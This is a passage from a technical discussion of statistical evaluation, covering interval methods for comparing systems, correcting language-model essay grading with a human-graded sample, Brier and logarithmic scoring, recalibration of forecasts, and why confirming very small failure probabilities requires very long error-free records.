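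For differences between two systems on rating scales such as 1 to 5, a Bayesian interval performed better in the simulations, and the package uses it by default. For pass-or-fail comparisons, a classical formula had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method from Bowyer and colleagues, and ran much faster. Arawjo kept a mainly frequentist framework because users can find priors hard to construct, some of the Bayesian intervals were wider than necessary, many Bayesian methods need more computing, and much of the intended audience expects classical results. Arawjo agrees that Bayesian methods have advantages in small studies and that their probability statements are closer to how people already read confidence intervals.

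This is a sensible choice for a general tool whose users have no particular prior knowledge. It is harder to justify for a safety assessor who has good evidence about similar systems, because a method that must work for every user cannot use that evidence. The simulations also did not test rare failures for a single system scored as pass or fail. The simulated pass rates went no higher than 98%, so the results do not show how the intervals behave when the failure probability is 1 in 1,000.

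None of the checks so far would detect an error in the recorded results. Arawjo demonstrates this with 860 student essays on four topics, which trained human raters had also scored. The average score from six language models differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), while the human scores did not (p = 0.47), even though the two sets of scores agreed well enough to pass a common standard. A model fitted to the language models' scores could have converged, matched its data and given similar results under different priors while describing the graders' biases. Arawjo proposes having humans grade a random sample and using it to correct the estimate and its uncertainty. Across 300 different random samples of 30 essays per topic, the corrected test found a significant difference only 5% of the time.

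### Scoring past predictions

An assessor can score predictions whose outcomes are known. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

In Olayinka's study, a Bayesian model that predicted the AI's decisions from the readers' answers scored 0.185, compared with about 0.23 for two standard machine-learning methods (lower is better). But the test nuclei came from the same five patients as the rest of the data. When Olayinka held out one patient at a time, the scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.43, so some of the predictions were much worse than always predicting 50%. A good score on familiar cases can therefore be a poor guide to performance on new ones.

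The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, so checking calibration separately is useful. Two of Olayinka's models were equally good at ranking cases by how likely a reader was to agree with the AI. Observed agreement was 54.7%, but one model predicted 56.0% on average and the other 51.6%.

Recalibration uses errors like these to correct later predictions. In its simplest form, an assessor whose 90% predictions have come true 80% of the time reports 80% instead. The same idea works for predicted times between software failures. If 70% of failures have arrived before the time that a method gave as an even chance, the assessor changes its 50% to 70%. When predictions take many different values, a common method fits a straight line to the log-odds:

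corrected log-odds = a + b × (stated log-odds)

A slope b below 1 means the predictions were too extreme. For one of the machine-learning methods in Olayinka's study, the intercept a was 0.026 and b was 0.739, so the correction changes a stated 90% to about 84% and a stated 10% to about 17%. The correction assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, which may not hold if the system or the forecasting method changes.

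Checking whether an assessor's confidence is justified requires a record with enough past errors. Suppose an assessor has made 100 independent predictions at 90% confidence. If that confidence is justified, the chance that 17 or more are wrong is only about 2%. If each prediction has only a 75% chance of being right, the chance rises to about 98%. A record of this size can therefore expose serious overconfidence at the 90% level.

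Suppose the 100 predictions were all made with 99.99% confidence, and all came true. The chance of this record is 99% if the confidence is justified, 90% if the predictions are right 99.9% of the time, and 37% if they are right only 99% of the time. The record is therefore less than three times as likely under the claimed 99.99% accuracy as under 99%, although 99% accuracy would mean 100 times as many errors. With a uniform prior on the error rate, the assessor could be 95% confident only that the rate was at most 2.9%. To be equally confident that it was at most 1 in 10,000, the assessor would need about 30,000 correct predictions in a row, the same number needed to show a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

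An error would be much more informative. Exactly one wrong prediction in 100 is about 37 times as likely at 99% accuracy as at 99.99%. But if 1% of predictions are wrong, stating 99.99% instead of 99% barely changes the expected Brier score, worsening it from 0.0099 to 0.0100. The expected logarithmic score, where each prediction scores minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, worsens from 0.056 to 0.092. The logarithmic score is therefore better for checking very confident claims, though it still depends on having errors to count.

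Recalibration can't make up for this shortage of errors. The line from Olayinka's study would turn a stated 99.99% into about 99.89%, roughly ten times as much doubt. But if most of the past predictions were between 10% and 90%, they would provide no evidence that the line holds near 99.99%.
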